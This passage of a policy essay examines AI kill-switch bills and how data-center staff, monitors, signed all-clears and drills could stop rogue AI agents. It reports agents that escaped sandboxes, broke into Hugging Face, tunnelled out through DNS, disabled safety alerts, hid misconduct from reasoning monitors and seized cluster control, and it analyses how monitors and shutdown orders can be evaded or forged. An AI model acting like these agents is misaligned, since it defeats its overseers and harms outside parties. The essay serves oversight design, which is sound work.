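The most detailed of the US bills is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. It would work like this:

1. The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power. They must keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down.
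2. A "covered incident" occurs. The system might sabotage a lawful instruction to shut down, hide its actions from a monitor, or pursue a goal that nobody intended. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.
3. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that the incident has occurred, and orders a proportionate response. This could be as mild as suspending one account.
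4. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and telemetry, and confirms that it has complied.
5. Officials check this through audits, telemetry or an inspection of the site.

The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that Homeland Security would get no direct access to the company's servers. A firm that only rents out the building would not be covered. Its technicians would be involved only if the AI company asked them to cut the power, and they would be following a customer's instruction.

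The bill might not have given the secretary the power to stop the Hugging Face break-in in July, even if the secretary had known everything the agents were doing. It excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately probing a system for weaknesses). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

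The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would avoid this problem. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's work on a model, including its internal use, if the work posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could act before any harm occurred, but someone would have to recognize that it was coming. OpenAI could not have warned the government before the Hugging Face break-in because it had not recognized what its agents were doing.

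The Kill Switch Act's penalties would affect small and large companies differently. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day. A company that barely met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum penalty would be about 15 times that revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year from its system, or about $137 million a day, could keep it running for about 15 percent of that revenue. The government could also take the company to court.

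The bill provides for appeals against an order, but it has no procedure for restarting a system. It does not specify what a company must fix first or who has to agree to the restart.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to stop with the companies. Anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, and the developer would be responsible for using it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can prevent. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could delay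 action. Eight days later, Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

Paul's objection is reasonable when applied to a switch required in every product that uses AI. It is weaker against the Kill Switch Act, which covers only very expensive systems with large revenues and allows responses milder than a shutdown. Kennedy's approach has a different weakness, which is that it leaves the decision with the developer, who already has the authority to stop its own system. The law would add a working switch without giving anyone else the authority to use it.

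The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027; otherwise a member will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may then improve, because Lieu is joining the House Democratic leadership and his party won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities are too small to end debate on most Senate bills, which takes 60 votes, or to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber.

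### A British plan that involved data centers

An amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have given facility staff more to do than any of the US bills. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the proposal by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, which 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI supported. The Secretary of State would have been able to order the shutdown of an AI system or a whole data center. Data center operators would have had to install the equipment needed to comply and hold regular emergency exercises.

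According to Mondaq, the government would need reasonable grounds to believe that the technology had been compromised and was likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or harm human life. It would have to give the operator as much notice as possible, and the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. After a shutdown, the operator would have to take measures against the risk and monitor for further incidents before resuming. This was the only one of the proposals with conditions for a restart.

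Facility staff would still have waited for an order. But regular exercises would have taught them which circuits to open, who was entitled to call them and how to confirm that the call was real. Confirming the call would matter a lot because an attacker could also use the shutdown equipment. The Indian Express mentions long-standing fears that hackers could take control of kill switches in other technology, such as smartphones.

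By September 14, the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US*. That headline is a fair objection to relying on a British switch against a system that runs abroad, but a weaker objection to having one for data centers in Britain.

### Two orders that people can carry out

Texas has a working system for disconnecting large data centers in a grid emergency, regardless of what their computers are doing. Under SB 6, a 2025 state law, new customers that draw 75 megawatts or more and connect after the end of that year must have equipment that lets their utility disconnect them in such an emergency. ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, continuously measures the grid's spare generating capacity. If this falls below about 1,500 megawatts and ERCOT does not expect it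 to recover within half an hour, ERCOT orders utilities to cut off customers. The utility can then disconnect the data center remotely, without the agreement of anyone in the building.

This works because ERCOT can measure the emergency. Its staff do not have to judge whether the data center is doing anything wrong, and they know roughly what will happen to the grid if they wait. No one has a comparable measure of the danger from an AI system. The law also aims only to relieve the grid, which it can do even if the data center switches to its generators and keeps every server running. ERCOT can ask some large customers to make that switch before it cuts anyone off.

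In the other example, AI systems were stopped. In June 2026, the US government used its power over exports to order Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Mythos and Fable, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mondaq reports that the government feared hackers could use Mythos to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic could not separate American users from others, so it disabled both models for everyone.

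The government issued the order on June 12 and lifted it on June 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Anthropic restored access the next day. For those 18 days, the government had authority over restoring access as well as stopping it.

Anthropic carried out the order by cutting off access to the models, so nobody in the data centers had to open a breaker. The order took effect quickly because it went to the one company that could cut off every user through software. The case was also easy because Anthropic obeyed and no agent was trying to keep running or had copied itself elsewhere.

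It also bluntly applied a law written for another purpose, and customers in Britain lost access without warning. Mondaq reports that US technology companies now want a law with objective and transparent rules for such orders. Clear rules would also help the people who carry out the orders, since they could check whether an order met the conditions.

### Do people use the authority to stop work?

Many dangerous industries give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that looks unsafe without asking a supervisor. US rules for offshore oil and gas platforms have required it since 2013. Anyone on the platform may stop work when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or serious environmental damage, and colleagues must comply immediately. Work resumes only after the person with ultimate authority on the platform decides that the danger has passed, and somebody must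 record that decision in writing.

Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had stop-work authority when the drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing eleven people. Earlier that evening, a test of whether the well was sealed showed 1,400 pounds per square inch of pressure in the drill pipe, where there should have been none. The crew discussed the reading, accepted a mistaken explanation for it and carried on.

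Some of the crew may also have been afraid to speak up. Five weeks earlier, reviewers hired by the rig's owner, Transocean, had surveyed the people on board. The US national commission on the disaster reported that 46 percent of those surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The reviewers still judged the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management. They asked whether other people feared reporting a danger, so the survey does not show how many workers would have hesitated to stop a job themselves.

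In a broader survey in 2010, the RAD Group asked employees in several industries how often they stepped in when they saw something unsafe. They reported doing so about two times in five. People may exaggerate how often they do the right thing, so the true share may be lower. But the RAD Group is a consultancy that sells training in how to intervene, so it has an interest in finding a problem.

People with the same authority to stop work can differ greatly in how often they use it. On many car assembly lines, workers can pull a cord when they see a fault, and the line stops if nobody fixes the fault quickly. The New York Times reported in 2007 that workers at a Toyota plant in Kentucky pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled it twice a week. The newspaper attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between workers and managers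 at Ford. Any other differences between the plants are unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap.

These figures are rough, and none compares accident rates with and without stop-work authority. They are consistent with the record of pilots, who have final authority over their aircraft but abandon the landing on only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. A technician would probably use such authority even less often than an offshore worker, who can see that a colleague is standing under a suspended load and may delay the job by a few minutes. The technician would have to shut down customers' machines because of a danger she cannot see.

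Authority to stop an AI system is also of little use without a working way to do so. According to ITPro, the software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent of their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60 percent it had forecast.

### What protects a technician who stops a system by mistake?

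A technician who shuts down a data hall and turns out to be wrong could lose her job, and how well the law protects her depends on where she works.

EU law gives staff the clearest protection. A 1989 directive on workplace safety requires employers to enable workers to act when they or others are in serious and imminent danger and their supervisor cannot be reached. The workers' actions must be appropriate given their knowledge and the technical means available to them. Employers may not put workers at a disadvantage for acting unless the workers were careless or negligent.

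British law has a similar rule. An employer may not dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect herself or others from a danger she reasonably believed to be serious and imminent. In 1999, an appeal tribunal decided that these "others" could be members of the public. The case involved a chef who had refused to cook chicken he considered unfit to eat. The rule might therefore cover a technician who cut the power to protect patients at a hospital under attack, even if the attack turned out to be harmless.

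However, she would have to show that her belief was reasonable, and normal power and temperature readings would give her almost no evidence for it. Her case would be much stronger if the developer's responders had phoned to say that they had lost control of an agent in her hall. A written record of the call would help her even if the responders were wrong.

In the United States, most employers can dismiss a worker for almost any reason the law does not forbid. But federal safety rules protect a worker who refuses a task because she reasonably fears death or serious injury and has no time to call an inspector. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* in 1980. Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen about 20 feet above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it and died.

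The Court also said that the rule gives workers no power to make their employer remove the danger or to order other people out of the area, and that a worker who relies on it risks dismissal if a court later finds that she acted unreasonably or in bad faith. The rule covers refusing to put oneself in danger, so it would not obviously protect a technician who switched off a customer's machines to protect strangers.

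Whistleblower laws protect people for reporting a danger, not for acting on it. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it covers only those whose job is to deal with serious safety risks, which leaves out a technician at another company. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also protect people who report dangers. It went to a House committee in May 2025, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the committee had not yet met to amend and vote on it by late November 2026. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who disable technical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring.

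An employer that stops a system on a government's order faces much less risk than a technician who stops one on her own judgment. According to Mondaq, Anthropic's standard terms let the company suspend services that it is legally forbidden to provide, and exclude liability for customers' resulting losses. A data center that cut off a paying customer because a technician was worried would have no order to cite and might have to compensate the customer.

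The U.S.-Canada task force that investigated the 2003 blackout considered the same problem for grid operators, since FirstEnergy's dispatchers had not used their authority to shed load. In its final report, it recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines. It also wanted lawmakers and regulators to state publicly that doing so is not a sign of failure. The protection depends on the guidelines because an operator can show that she followed them even if the blackout she feared would never have happened. A technician who shuts down an AI system usually has no such guidelines to follow.

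## What information and authority would make staff an effective check?

Grid operators can cite approved guidelines when they shed load, and a data center could write guidelines for its technicians too. The guidelines would have to name an event that obliges a technician to act, because she can rarely tell from her own readings when she should. The event could be an order from someone who has recognized the danger, an alarm from a monitor, or the absence of a regular all-clear. She could also act on the judgment of an on-site specialist who can tell what the AI system is doing.

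| Arrangement | Information needed | Authority needed | Likely miss | Likely false alarm | Abuse or deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff carry out authenticated orders | Whether the order is genuine and which machines it covers | A standing duty to obey | Nobody gives the order in time | The person giving it is mistaken | Someone forges an order or blocks a real one |
| Staff respond to alarms from monitors outside the AI's reach | What each alarm requires, and where | Permission to stop without asking | The monitor overlooks the danger, or staff no longer believe it | Harmless work resembles misbehavior | An agent disables the monitor or floods staff with alarms |
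| Staff stop by default | Whether a valid all-clear arrived on time | A standing instruction to stop | Someone sends all-clears without checking | A connection fails | Someone forges all-clears, or cuts the connection to force a shutdown |
| A specialist judges the system's behavior | The system's task, permissions, actions and reasoning text | Power to stop it, or to advise someone who can | She reads too little or trusts a wrong summary | She misreads unusual but permitted work | Someone persuades, threatens or bribes her |

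### Carrying out an order

A technician who just carries out orders needs only to confirm that an order is genuine and know which cables or breakers it covers. Her employer's contracts would also have to allow the stop, so that obeying the order did not leave the company liable to its customers.

Staff who wait for an order to stop an AI system depend on someone else to recognize the danger. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, and a technician waiting for its order would have waited just as long.

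A way to order shutdowns is also a way to sabotage a data center. A criminal, or an AI agent with access to a telephone, could imitate the voice of an executive. The technician could call back on a number agreed beforehand, and the data center could require approval from several people who hold separate keys. Suppose there are three keyholders. Staff can reach each of them within 15 minutes 95 percent of the time, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of stealing any particular key. With these invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

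| Keys required | A real order gets through | An attacker can forge an order |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.99% | 3% |
| Any two of the three | 99.3% | 0.03% |
| All three | 85.7% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of the three keys makes forgery a hundred times less likely than requiring one, and real orders still nearly always get through. But this calculation is valid only if the keyholders fail independently. If all three worked for the developer and used the same phone system, a single outage could make them all unreachable, and a single break-in could expose all their keys. It would be safer to give one key each to the developer, the cloud company and an outside evaluator.

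The two-key rule also helps against coercion, since someone who wanted to force or prevent a shutdown would have to threaten two keyholders. But they could instead threaten the technician who carries out the order. A data center can prepare for this by having a second person who is able to carry it out, and by agreeing on a duress code, an ordinary-sounding phrase that signals that the speaker is under threat.

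### Responding to an alarm

The technician can't read the customer's data, but monitoring software could run where the data is already decrypted and send her only the severity of the alarm and the numbers of the affected racks. This would address most of the objection about customer secrecy, because she would learn that something was wrong without seeing any prompts or medical records. The customer would still have to accept the monitoring, perhaps as a condition of renting a large amount of computing power.

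The AI system must not be able to change the system that monitors it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and switched off alerts in a system that watches for misbehavior by its models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) quotes the company as having no "satisfying explanation" yet. Monitors therefore need their own credentials, which no agent can use. The records they read also need protection, and OpenAI has recommended keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A regular test signal would let the technician tell whether a monitor has nothing to report or has stopped working, which FirstEnergy's operators could not do in 2003.

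Alarm fatigue is harder to prevent. People who hear many false alarms respond to later ones more slowly or not at all. OpenAI tries to keep the number down by filtering alerts in stages, which it described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains the stages:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little. It also sends on a random 5 percent of the activity they pass as harmless.
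2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning text and tool use.
3. An AI investigator reconstructs what happened. It can read the available history of the agent's work and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other outside evidence before it pages a person.

Frontier training runs and OpenAI's internal coding work skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer.

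Filtering reduces false alarms but can also discard real dangers, as an invented example shows. Suppose agents carry out a million harmless actions in a day, and the probes wrongly flag 2 percent of them. That makes 20,000 alerts, and the random sample adds 49,000 more. If the reviewer wrongly forwards 1 percent of these and the investigator 1 percent of the rest, staff get about seven false pages a day, which they can handle. But if the probes, reviewer and investigator each recognize 90 percent of the dangerous actions they see, only about 73 percent of dangerous actions lead to a page. The random sample adds little because it picks up only one in twenty of the dangers that the probes miss.

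A technician should probably not receive even seven false pages a day, because stopping machines at the breaker does much more damage than pausing an agent. The developer's responders could receive every page, and the technician could receive only those that nobody answered or that a software stop failed to resolve.

### OpenAI's rules since the break-in

OpenAI's own procedure now comes close to pausing an activity by default after an alarm. In its August report, OpenAI says it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system that would terminate an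 evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, the on-call staff let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the rule, they would need evidence that it was safe to continue.

The monitoring rule covers training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended the rule in August to all tool use by its Astra models. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power needed for the inference it covers.

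OpenAI also promised to clarify who may pause or terminate activity, isolate systems, have affected companies notified, and approve a restart. It was still developing its list of behaviors that require escalation, but the examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents, both of which the responders had found on June 27.

An incident on September 20 tested the new procedure. A training agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot by hiding its requests in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says monitors detected this about 15 minutes later and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. Under the 30-minute rule, the run should have been paused within about 50 minutes of the breach,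 but it continued for about two and a half hours. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, a Hebrew news report that cites Fortune, adds that the automatic stop mechanism had failed and engineers had to stop the run by hand.

OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room, which takes no more than 35 seconds after a stop order to keep a research job's model from producing further output. The control sits in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each job having a working off switch. This fixes the last step, carrying out the stop order. But in September, more than two hours passed after a person started looking at the alert, and a faster switch would not have helped while people were still deciding whether to use it.

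OpenAI claimed in August that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. In October, it added that when it replayed the agents' recorded behavior in a simulation, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

These are OpenAI's own results, and no outside group had published a validation of the simulation when the company announced it. Agents were already on the internet at 00:06 on July 8, about 76 hours before a Hugging Face server first revealed internal data. OpenAI therefore seems to be counting from a later event, perhaps an agent's July 9 takeover of the virtual machine around its sandbox. OpenAI also improved its detection of this kind of behavior after studying the incident, and a monitor will usually do better on a case its designers have already seen.

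### What can monitors learn from a model's reasoning?

Chain-of-thought monitoring can give staff an agent's own statement of what it intends to do, which no instrument in the building provides. The agents in July often wrote that they were exceeding their instructions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls a model more monitorable if its reasoning and actions let monitors detect unsafe behavior reliably. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

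OpenAI has reported that monitorability is lower for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, so a monitor that worked well on the July agents might catch less of what Astra does.

Training can also teach a model to hide its reasoning. If a model receives a lower reward whenever its reasoning text reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct rather than stop it. OpenAI says it has seen agents do this, so the company leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample. It also recommends that automated graders never see the reasoning text. This protects evidence of misconduct, but developers then have to discourage the misconduct by other means.

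Even honest text can be misinterpreted. After the September incident, OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS and monitors had rated the alerts too low in severity. Sometimes the monitoring system concluded that an agent's attempt to get out had failed because the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, even though it had reached an outside service.

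Interpretability research studies the computation inside a model instead of the text it writes. Activation probes, a practical product of this research, can check a model at every token it generates. A probe produces a score for a pattern that researchers have trained it to detect. The score does not explain what the model is trying to do, and OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. But a model that left a plan out of its reasoning text might not be able to remove every trace of it from its internal activity. An alert from a probe and an alert from the text could therefore confirm each other better than two readings of the same text.

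Monitoring also has gaps. OpenAI did not run its misalignment monitors on the July evaluations. On June 18, one of its agents got into an Australian health services portal without authorization, and OpenAI did not find out until August 11, during a review of its models' activity. For outside customers, OpenAI's system can pause some conversations and inform the user, and businesses can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The system does not routinely escalate cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. If a company were using an agent to hack others, as in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, the alerts might go only to that company.

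### Stopping when no all-clear arrives

Train drivers on many railways have to press a button or pedal at intervals, and the brakes come on if they don't. A data hall could work in a similar way:

1. Every hour, a responder at the developer reviews the monitors and sends a digitally signed all-clear.
2. A device in the hall checks the signature and the time.
3. If no valid message arrives, facility staff phone the responder on a separate line.
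4. If they still have no valid all-clear after ten minutes, they ask the cloud company to pause the workload.
5. If the pause fails, they disconnect the network and then the power.

Stopping the system is the technician's normal duty when the message is missing, so she doesn't have to understand AI or have the courage to make an unusual decision. This also makes it harder to blame her for the outage.

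The cost depends on how often messages fail for harmless reasons. With one message an hour, or 8,760 a year, a failure rate of one in a thousand would cause about nine needless stops a year if each failure stopped the hall. At the earlier figure of $5 million per needless outage, they would cost about $44 million a year. If staff waited for two missed messages in a row, and the failures were independent, a needless stop would happen about once in 114 years. But network faults often last longer than an hour, so needless stops would be much more frequent than that, and the extra wait would give a dangerous system another hour. The phone call in step 3 is probably the cheaper safeguard.

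An all-clear can be sent without anyone checking that the system is safe. A responder who has sent several thousand may stop reading the monitors before sending another, and a company under pressure may let software send them. The message would be more useful if the sender had to confirm specific facts, such as that no agent in the hall had reached the internet in the past hour and that the monitors had passed a test.

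Sabotage is a stronger objection here than in the other arrangements, because an attacker who wants to shut down the data center only needs to cut its connection. Two independent lines would make this harder. Someone who wants to keep a dangerous system running would have to force the responder to keep sending all-clears, since killing or kidnapping her would stop the machines. She could include a duress code in the message, which the data center could treat as a missing message.

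### A specialist on shift

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every US nuclear plant to have a shift technical advisor, a person with engineering training who could assess the reactor's condition and advise the shift supervisor. The supervisor stayed in command. During the 1979 accident, an engineer free of other duties might have realized that the water in the core was boiling. The advisor's second task was to study operating experience so that the plant learned from earlier incidents. That would have mattered too, because the kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open before.

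The NRC's 1985 policy, set out in a letter to plant owners, let plants keep a separate advisor or give the task to a senior operator. NRC's *Issue 134* explains that one way for the senior operator to qualify was to hold a bachelor's degree in engineering technology or physical science. Jesse Ebersole, who chaired the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards, had objected to combining the two roles. According to the NRC's 1984 reply, he feared that an advisor who was also an operator would lose an independent, "diverse" perspective.

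Ebersole's worry applies to data centers. A shift manager who took a course in AI would still be responsible for keeping the machines running, and so would have the same conflict of intentions as the technician. A separate specialist would avoid that conflict, but the staffing would be expensive. Covering one position around the clock takes about five people, so a company with 40 sites would need about 200 specialists to keep one on duty at each.

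Her job would also be harder than the reactor advisor's, because she would have to judge millions of words of agents' text instead of a few physical quantities. Even the three investigators of the July attack relied on AI to do this, and Semafor reported that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, "semi-jokingly" called the result a "slop-vestigation". A specialist alone on a night shift would depend on AI summaries at least as much. She could do more good by checking particular alerts against the agent's instructions and permissions than by trying to watch everything.

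The person who reviews an AI system's logs can do most of that work remotely. The one advantage of working on site is that the reviewer can walk over to the technician and say what to switch off. An agent that had taken over the company's phones and messages could not imitate a face-to-face instruction.

Customers would object to this arrangement more than to any other, because the specialist has to read their work. They would accept it more easily if she worked for the developer, or for an evaluator bound to confidentiality, and could view logs without copying them. Her access would also make her a target for spies. Someone might bribe or threaten her, or an AI system might talk her out of a stop, so her decision to stop should take effect immediately, and dismissing a severe alert should require a second person's agreement.

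European rules for algorithmic trading offer a less demanding model. RTS 6, a regulation that has applied since January 2018, covers investment firms whose programs trade on their own. Compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the law, must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and be in continuous contact with people who have detailed technical knowledge. They must also have direct access to the firm's kill function, or direct contact at all times with someone who does. The kill function cancels any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders.

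RTS 6 also requires firms to generate real-time alerts within five seconds of an event and to know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Knight Capital's staff lacked nearly all of this in 2012.

A data center could apply the same division of labor. The shift lead would know which halls run AI agents and roughly what kinds of work the customer has declared, and would have a tested line to the developer's responders and to the platform engineers. She would not need to read a transcript. Unlike compliance staff, who work for the firm whose algorithms they check, a shift lead often works for a different company from the one that runs the agents, so the contract would have to include a duty to answer her calls.

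### Replaying June 27 to July 13

The July incident can serve as a thought experiment. Suppose OpenAI's agents had run in a data center with staff on duty at all hours, and that one of the four arrangements had been in place by June 27. The entries below are judgments about what would probably have happened:

| Arrangement | June 27: alert about a port sweep | July 4 to 7: outage, repair and restart | July 8 to 13: internet access and break-in |
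|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | No order, since responders saw no need to stop | An order was possible, but OpenAI was already acting through software | No order, since nobody at OpenAI knew |
| Alarms | A pause, if crossing a boundary counted as a true alarm | A pause, with approval needed to restart | A pause before the break-in, if the monitor worked as OpenAI claims |
| Default stop | No stop, since responders would have sent the all-clear | A stop, if the outage interrupted the all-clears | No stop, unless the all-clear required a check for internet access |
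| Specialist | Perhaps a stop | Probably an objection to the restart | Perhaps a stop, if she read the right logs |

Alarms do best in this replay, but they would have needed a careful definition of a false positive. Under a 30-minute rule, the responders on June 27 might have declared the alert false because they had traced it to a hacking test. An alert should count as false only if no agent crossed a boundary.

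The default stop would probably have failed on the days that mattered most, because OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack and would have kept sending the all-clear in good faith. July 11 was a Saturday, and if nobody had been available to send it, the agents would have stopped for a reason unrelated to Hugging Face.

The specialist's best chance came from the advisor's second task, remembering earlier incidents. Someone with that job could have connected the May and June sightings of the message board before the tests restarted on July 7.

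Facility staff add little in any row, because OpenAI could have stopped these agents through software whenever it decided to. Staff would have mattered more if the software stop had failed or the agents had taken control of it. This is a real possibility, since agents gained administrator control over one of OpenAI's research clusters on July 19.

### Should the authority belong to someone else?

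One could conclude that facility staff should have no authority over AI systems, and that the developer or an outside evaluator should decide when to stop one. The developer has the logs and monitors, and it can pause a single agent, while a technician can only shut down a rack. The developer is therefore better placed to recognize danger and act first.

But the developer also loses money when it stops the system, while outsiders may bear much of the harm if it doesn't. An evaluator has less of this conflict, but evaluators have so far had much less access. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, weeks after the attack, and evaluators who arrive that late cannot stop anything in time. An evaluator with the power to order a stop would need to receive severe alerts at the same time as the developer's own responders.

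Facility staff can still play a role that fits what they know. They can carry out a shutdown order when software fails, and confirm from the power readings that the machines have stopped. They can also refuse to switch a hall back on until both the developer and the evaluator approve. This requires no judgment about AI, since the technician only has to check two signatures. Waiting for approval would delay the developer, and a careless evaluator could make the delay long, so the rules would need a deadline for the evaluator's answer.

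### Testing whether the check works

A company can show that it has a stop button and has trained its staff without knowing whether they would press it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways for auditors to check oversight under the EU AI Act. The first is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training. It is easy to apply, but a company can pass it without having effective oversight. The second is an empirical test, in which people oversee a system for a set period and auditors record whether they detect its problems and intervene. This gives real evidence but takes time and expertise, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt.

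For a data center, an empirical test could be a drill with planted cases:

1. Testers build a harmless agent that breaks a rule, for example by contacting a computer outside its sandbox that the testers own.
2. They also build lookalikes that do something unusual but permitted, such as an authorized hacking test.
3. They run both at random times among ordinary work, on machines where a stop will not hurt customers. A small group knows about the drill and can end it.
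4. They record when the alarm sounded, when a person looked at it, when somebody decided, and when the agent stopped.
5. Someone independent checks that the agent's credentials no longer work and that no queued task is still running.

The test needs lookalikes because a team that stopped everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Suppose one team stops 24 of 30 rule-breaking agents and 3 of 60 lookalikes. Its hit rate is 80 percent and its false-alarm rate is 5 percent, which gives a sensitivity, d′, of about 2.5. A team with only power and temperature readings might stop 6 of the 30 and 12 of the 60, making both rates 20 percent and d′ zero. Testers could randomly assign shifts to different arrangements and compare the results, much as Langer and colleagues propose for different oversight designs.

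The times would be as useful as the scores. A drill in September could have shown OpenAI that its monitors were quick but its stopping procedure was slow, before an incident with a real agent revealed it.

It takes many drills to show that misses are rare. If a team stops all 30 planted agents, its true miss rate could still be as high as almost 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 drills without a miss, or 25 years at one a month. Software can run hundreds of planted cases against the monitors in a day, so the few drills a team can run should focus on the steps that involve people.

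Drills can also reveal that an apparently well-staffed check hardly works. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had smuggled fake weapons or explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners had training, equipment and the authority to stop a passenger, so a checklist of those things would have missed the problem.

Good scores can also mislead, because staff may learn what the testers' agents look like, and a capable AI system may behave well whenever it recognizes a test. Testers should therefore keep inventing new cases, preferably without telling the people who build the monitors. Langer and colleagues also ask how often to repeat such tests, for instance after the AI system or the staff change. AI developers update their models every few months, so staff drilled once a year would often be overseeing a different model from the one they were tested on.

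The company should also set the pass mark before the first drill. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it had done as the best possible option.
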